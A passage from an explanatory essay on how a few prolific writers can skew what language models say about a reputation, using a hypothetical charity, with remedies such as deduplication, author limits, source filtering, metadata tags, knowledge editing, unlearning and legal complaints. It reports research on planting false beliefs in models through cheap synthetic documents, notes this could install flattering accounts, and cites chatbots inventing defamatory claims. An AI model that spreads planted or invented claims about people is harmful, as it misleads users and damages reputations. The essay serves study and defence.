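n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers from each model. If mentions fell from 20% to 10%, n would be 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196. The questions should include open ones, such as "What is LessWrong?", and direct ones, such as "Which political movements do people associate with LessWrong?" They should also use both spellings, "LessWrong" and "Less Wrong". Even 196 answers would show only that these two models differ. They wouldn't show that the edit caused the difference.

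To test the cause, a researcher could take one open model and continue its training on several versions of the same collection:

- with the disputed sentence and without the essay;
- with the essay and without the sentence;
- with both; and
- with neither.

The researcher would repeat each version with different random orders of the documents. To measure one editor's influence fully, the researcher would also need a version of the Wikipedia article that restored what the editor had deleted, such as the survey. The researcher would also have to decide how to treat newspaper stories that may have borrowed from Wikipedia or RationalWiki.

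After all that work, the effect of one sentence on a large model's memory might be too small to detect. But a chatbot that searched the web between 2019 and 2024 could have fetched the article and read the sentence directly. That effect is much easier to test, because Wikipedia keeps every version of the page. An outsider could give a chatbot the versions from just before and just after the removal and ask the same questions about each. Adding TracingWoodgrains's essay to some of the trials would show how much a reply from the other side changes the answer.

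## Ways to limit the influence of a few writers

A Wikipedia editor can remove a disputed sentence in seconds, but this doesn't change models already trained on it. Developers can change a model's training text, how it learns from that text, what it retains afterwards and how it answers. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on false claims, and one that corrects a false date may do little about unfair emphasis.

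### Removing copies

Most developers already use deduplication. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current version. The software first removes exact copies. It then computes a compact signature for each remaining document from short overlapping runs of tokens, so it only has to compare documents with similar signatures. For each pair, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. If the two are close enough, it deletes the one that ranks lower on a list that accounts for source and quality. The developers accept that it will sometimes delete a document that isn't a copy, because they want it to be fast and to miss few duplicates.

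If a newspaper reprints the critic's blog post about Tellwick with small changes, and the ranking places newspapers above blogs, the software deletes the blog post. The model then trains on the complaint once instead of twice, but a side effect is that the remaining version may not mention the critic.

Deduplication works well against exact repetition but less well against altered copies. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Lee and colleagues that removing repeated passages cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) trained four small models on invented 100-token passages and altered versions of them. A version with ten tokens replaced added 60–65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy did, depending on the model. A version with half the tokens replaced still added 13–19% as much.

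Such near-copies are common. In a training collection from which duplicate documents had already been removed, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 that differed by about a tenth. If each near-copy has 60% of the effect of an exact copy, those 3,000 would have the same effect as 1,800 exact copies. Removing only the exact copies would therefore leave well over half of the total effect.

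Paraphrases are a harder problem. More capable models learn from rewordings much as they do from exact copies, and *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* reports that in its tests this was true even of translations into Chinese, French and German. Shilov and colleagues found that memorisation depended mostly on shared words and hardly at all on shared meaning, which suggests that a thorough paraphrase adds little. But they measured memory for exact wording in small models, and the critic's influence doesn't depend on a model remembering exact words.

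A developer could delete paraphrases by comparing meanings instead of words. This would have a serious drawback, because the software would not distinguish ten people who had each read Tellwick's accounts and reached the same conclusion from ten people who had copied one critic.

### Limiting each author

Consider again the critic who wrote 50 documents calling Tellwick "discredited", while 99 other people each wrote one calling it "respected". A developer could keep at most c documents per author on a subject, which would give the critic a share of

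share = c / (c + 99)

A less strict rule keeps every document but gives each one less weight the more its author has written. If the developer divides each document's weight by the square root of the number of documents by its author, the critic's 50 documents together count as about 7.1 documents.

| Rule | Critic's share of the text | Effective number of authors |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 33.6% | 8.5 |
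| At most ten documents per author | 9.2% | 60 |
| Square-root weighting | 6.7% | 76 |
| At most five documents per author | 4.8% | 87 |
| One document per author | 1.0% | 100 |

If the retired auditor who has read every set of Tellwick's accounts wrote the 50 documents, a limit of one document per author would still discard 49 of the auditor's reports and keep 99 passing comments. If each report covered a different year, the limit would remove 49 years of evidence, and its only benefit would be a more even distribution of authors.

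A writer can get around the limit by using several accounts. If the critic spreads the 50 documents over ten names, a limit of five per author removes nothing, and the critic's share stays at 33.6%. With a limit of one, the ten accounts together still supply 9.2% of the text. With fifty accounts, each holding one document, no limit would reduce the critic's share. The rule therefore restricts people who write under one name more than people who use several.

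Author limits would also be difficult to apply, which may be why there seem to be no published tests of them. Many web pages don't reliably identify an author, and Wikipedia articles have many authors. The limit would have to apply to each subject separately, because 50 documents by one writer could be a large share of the writing on a subject but a negligible share of a collection of billions. Limiting each website would be easier, because every crawled page has an address, but it would treat a forum with 10,000 members the same as a blog with one author.

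### Excluding sources

A developer can also leave a source out rather than give it less weight. In March 2026, the Latvian company Tilde described doing this for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model that supports 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain how they filtered out Russian state propaganda, which they believe no developer had done before.

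The developers began with lists of blocked websites, which included the Pravda network. EU sanctions ban the distribution of several Russian state-controlled outlets, and national regulators such as Latvia's media council have restricted other sites. The developers describe compliance with these bans as a legal obligation, "not a research decision or an editorial choice".

The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda, so the developers used a program to group documents by words that tend to occur together. The developers themselves chose which of the 200 resulting clusters to remove, and they removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

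Their reason is that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and suppresses favourable writing about LGBT people. Text on these subjects is therefore one-sided, and the amount of it is poor evidence of what Russians think. This is a good argument. The study of Chinese state media by Waight and colleagues suggests that blocking websites isn't enough, since much of the state's text appeared on unofficial sites.

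But the filter removes text by subject, whatever its point of view, so it would presumably also remove an exile's essay against the war. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss social and cultural nuances found in places like forums. They also base part of their case for the filter on NewsGuard's disputed audit of chatbots.

Nobody knows whether the filter worked. The developers did not test for political bias, and they decided against training a comparison model without the filter because of the cost. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. When asked about the war in Russian, the model will rely largely on what it learned in other languages. That may be enough, because when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false claim only in English, it repeated the claim just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

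For a small charity, the decision would be harder to justify. No court or regulator has ruled on the critic's blog, so a company's employees would have to decide whether it is reliable. Existing ratings don't settle the question. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which uses Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as a standard, warns that they are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Tilde published its reasons, so outsiders can object to them, but nobody could do so if a developer quietly excluded Tellwick's critic.

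### Labels that show where text came from

A developer can keep a source and tell the model where the text came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method in which developers put each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. They leave the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model also works without them. Models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters all benefited. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that models learned faster with web addresses.

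Faster learning doesn't mean better judgement about sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested such judgement more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on statements of which alias belonged to whom, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did. They then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions and answers. The model relied more on statements with the tag that had been reliable before.

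The difference was small, but it grew with model size. There was also an exception that the researchers couldn't explain. When they asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on statements with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one.

If large models learn in this way from ordinary text, a website that other sources often contradict should lose influence. That would help more with false dates than with judgments about reputation, because there is rarely an answer to check a judgment against. Getting every date right might even give a critic's unfair conclusion more influence.

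Slocum and colleagues tested explicit warnings by putting a notice at the top of each training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In one version, they also pointed out which parts were false. The notices weakened belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. The model could easily identify the documents as false when asked about them, but it had still learned from them. A label such as "opinion of one critic" might therefore do little to stop a model from learning a plausible accusation against Tellwick.

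A different kind of label may keep a claim separate from a model's other beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained on documents about 1,025 facts, with a tag stating the fact before each document. The model learned to believe a false fact when its tag was present. The researchers tried three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model's weights. Without the tag, the model didn't believe the fact at the lowest rate, but it did at the two higher ones. Developers might one day use such tags to teach a model what a critic thinks without making it agree, but they would have to check that it didn't adopt the critic's view when the tag was absent.

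Source-aware training teaches a model to cite the documents it learned from. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes several versions. The simplest adds an identifier to each document. Another generates extra text that links facts to their sources, which in one case added 1.47 billion tokens of training. The extra training happens only once, whereas a model that retrieves pages needs about 130 times as much input for every question. A model trained to cite its sources could cite a single blog for its account of Tellwick, although citing a source doesn't prove that the source caused the answer.

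### Correcting a finished model

Once a model is finished, a developer can try knowledge editing, which changes selected weights to replace one association with another. Slocum and colleagues tested a leading method, AlphaEdit, and found that it often changed one part of a claim but not its consequences. Adding more edits didn't reliably help. AlphaEdit also needs short statements that link a subject to an object, such as "Tellwick was founded in 1998", which rules out claims like "Tellwick has learned from its mistake".

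Training on many documents worked much better. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, averaging about 500 tokens each. Generating all the documents for a claim cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model. A developer could use the same method to replace a false claim with a true one or to install a flattering account of a favoured client, and the low cost makes both easier.

The method also made models bring up the subject when nobody had asked. A model trained on false claims about a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentioned that drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web text reduced the problem without eliminating it. A model trained on 40,000 documents clearing Tellwick might mention Tellwick's withdrawn report to people who had never heard of it.

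Even a successful correction may be shallow. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false capital cities, such as Berlin for France, and then on the true ones. In direct comparisons, the corrected models preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time. The researchers then had a simple program pick a capital from eight cities using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The program was right 10.8% of the time with the corrected models, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. It was right 88.4% of the time with models that had received the same correction but never learned the false capitals.

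The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, with accuracy in the game falling from 88.8% before correction to 82.7% after it. A critic's documents normally appear beside other people's, so this result is probably the better guide to Tellwick's case. Both results come from one model and only three training runs. Tian and Rizoiu also tried further training on text that left out the false claims. The model then began its answer with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121, so developers can't count on such claims fading by themselves.

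The same study included a real case closer to a damaged reputation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the posts, a model included claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

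Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages contained the phrase "arrests for arson", 58% of answers falsely claimed arrests if the number was correct (24), and 67% did if it was 183. When the passages described the charges correctly, no answers made that claim, whichever number was used. A developer who corrected only the date of Tellwick's withdrawn report might likewise leave the story of a disgraced institute intact.

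Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge rather than replace it. A common method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. The knowledge often remains in the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts the models had supposedly forgotten, which restored 88% of the original accuracy on the others. Unlearning the critic's posts could also remove the accurate information that Tellwick once withdrew a report.

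Post-training can change how a model expresses its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. Developers can write training examples in which the model attributes a disputed judgement to the people who hold it, rather than stating it as fact. For example, the model might write that one longstanding critic considers Tellwick discredited because of the withdrawn report, and that two parliamentary committees have relied on Tellwick's work. Readers can then judge the critic's reason for themselves.

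To attribute a view, a model must know who holds it, and ordinary pretraining often loses that information. A model that has learned how attributions are worded but not who holds the view may invent "scholars", as GPT-5-mini possibly did in its encyclopedia articles. "Critics say" is also a poor attribution if there is only one critic.

### While the chatbot is answering

A chatbot that shows its sources lets users discover when all its links lead to the same person's writing. This takes little work to provide, but users have to open the links, and the pages may not reveal that they share an author. Stating the shared origin in the answer is more helpful. Software can also pass the model only one report from each chain of copies, or a developer can retrain the model to resist repetition, as Schuster and colleagues did. Researchers have tried both methods only in simplified settings.

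Telling a model which sources to distrust does not work reliably. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models two texts to summarise and told them to ignore the unreliable one. No model fully succeeded. In one comparison, the unreliable text influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29% of those by GPT-4o and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports a similar weakness. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions along with a prediction of the answer, and stated how often the predictor was right. If a question has four options, the predictor is right with probability a, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, then the odds on the option it names should change by a factor of

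3a / (1 − a)

At 25%, the factor is 1, so a sensible reader would ignore the prediction. At 0%, the named option must be wrong. Yet the two models tested, from the Gemma and Qwen families, moved substantially towards the named option in both cases.

Trust labels can also have unintended effects. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes models that check claims against texts labelled by trustworthiness. The researchers swapped the labels without changing the texts. As intended, the models became less confident and asked for more searches when the texts were labelled less trustworthy. But the swap also changed their verdicts in 4–23% of cases for Qwen3 models and 16–50% for Veri-R1. In one Qwen3 model, 78% of the changes were to or from "not enough information". It is reasonable for a model to withhold a verdict because its sources are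 doubtful, but not to switch from "supported" to "refuted", because distrusting a text gives no reason to believe the opposite. For example, a chatbot that distrusted the critic's blog might deny that Tellwick ever withdrew a report.

When evidence is thin, a chatbot can decline to give a verdict. Huang reviews a method that scores each possible next token in three ways: from the model's memory, from the retrieved text, and under an instruction to decline. It combines them as

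score = m · memory + r · retrieved + (1 − m − r) · decline

where m and r reflect the model's confidence in its memory and in the retrieved text. If m is 0.1 and r is 0.2, declining gets 70% of the weight.

This method is weak for disputed reputations because, as Huang points out, confidence is not evidence of truth. If the critic's page is the only one about Tellwick and is clearly argued, r may be high and the chatbot will answer. Another method is to put the same question to the model several times and decline to answer if the responses disagree, but a model that has learned from one critic may give the same answer every time. Counting independent authors would make more sense. A chatbot could report what its sources contain but withhold any overall verdict if, say, fewer than three people wrote them. This rule is untested, and a chatbot following it would sometimes withhold a careful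 auditor's justified warning from a donor who needed it.

### When balance misleads

A chatbot that always presents two sides to avoid siding with anyone can misrepresent well-founded criticism. If nine of ten accountants found the same serious fault in Tellwick's books, and the tenth, a friend of the director, found nothing wrong, "opinions differ" would be true but badly misleading. Croatian Wikipedia similarly gave deniers' victim counts for Jasenovac the same weight as historians'.

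Giving each side equal space in an answer can even increase a prolific writer's influence. The critic with 50 documents wrote 34% of the text but would get 50% of the answer.

In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI asked them to give each view weight in proportion to its support and factual accuracy. That is a better aim, but support is hard to measure when a few people have written most of the record. The reasons given for a view are often easier to check than the number of people who hold it. If the critic cites a page of the accounts and the admirer cites nothing, the chatbot can tell the user so, however much either has written.

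### What the person or organisation can do

Tellwick can begin by correcting the public record under its own name. On Wikipedia, the director can propose a change on the article's talk page, disclose the connection and supply sources. Tellwick can also publish a free, dated account of the withdrawn report, so that a chatbot that finds the critic's page may also find the reply. The bushfire results suggest that this account should describe accurately what happened and not merely dispute a figure. A long rebuttal that repeats "discredited" in every paragraph might strengthen the association. Asking friends to post praise without disclosing the request would only create another small, hidden group of writers.

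Tellwick can also complain to the chatbot's developer, who can quickly stop its search system from using a particular page. Removing a claim from a trained model is much harder, so the developer may block certain outputs instead. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he went to prison over a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error instead of producing his name. Blocking a name suppresses true statements along with false ones and affects everyone who shares it.

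In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. It protects only living people, so Tellwick's director could use it but Tellwick couldn't. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The answer also included true details about his family and home town. ChatGPT stopped making the accusation after OpenAI gave it web search, but noyb argued that the false information could still be inside the model.

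The best-known defamation suits concern claims that a model allegedly invented:

- Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT had carried warnings about errors, and Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any damage.
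- Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over a claim by its chatbot that he had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August, and he became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI. In October 2025 he sued Google over other alleged inventions.
- Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-written search summary that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. The company says this was false and cost it customers.

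A settlement sets no precedent, and the Georgia ruling depended heavily on the specific facts. A company that can show lost customers has a stronger case than Walters did.

These suits don't test what happens when a chatbot repeats an accusation that somebody really made. In American law, a person who repeats a defamatory claim can usually be held liable just like its author. But a US statute, Section 230, protects online services from liability for information that others provide, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a chatbot that rewords a web page. The statute seems more likely to cover a quotation the chatbot retrieved than a claim it invented. Tellwick could sue the critic instead, but it would have to identify the critic and would usually have to show that the claim was a false statement of fact. The word "discredited" may count as an opinion. Tellwick would have no grounds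 to sue over an article with four accurate paragraphs about the withdrawn report and half a sentence about the committees.
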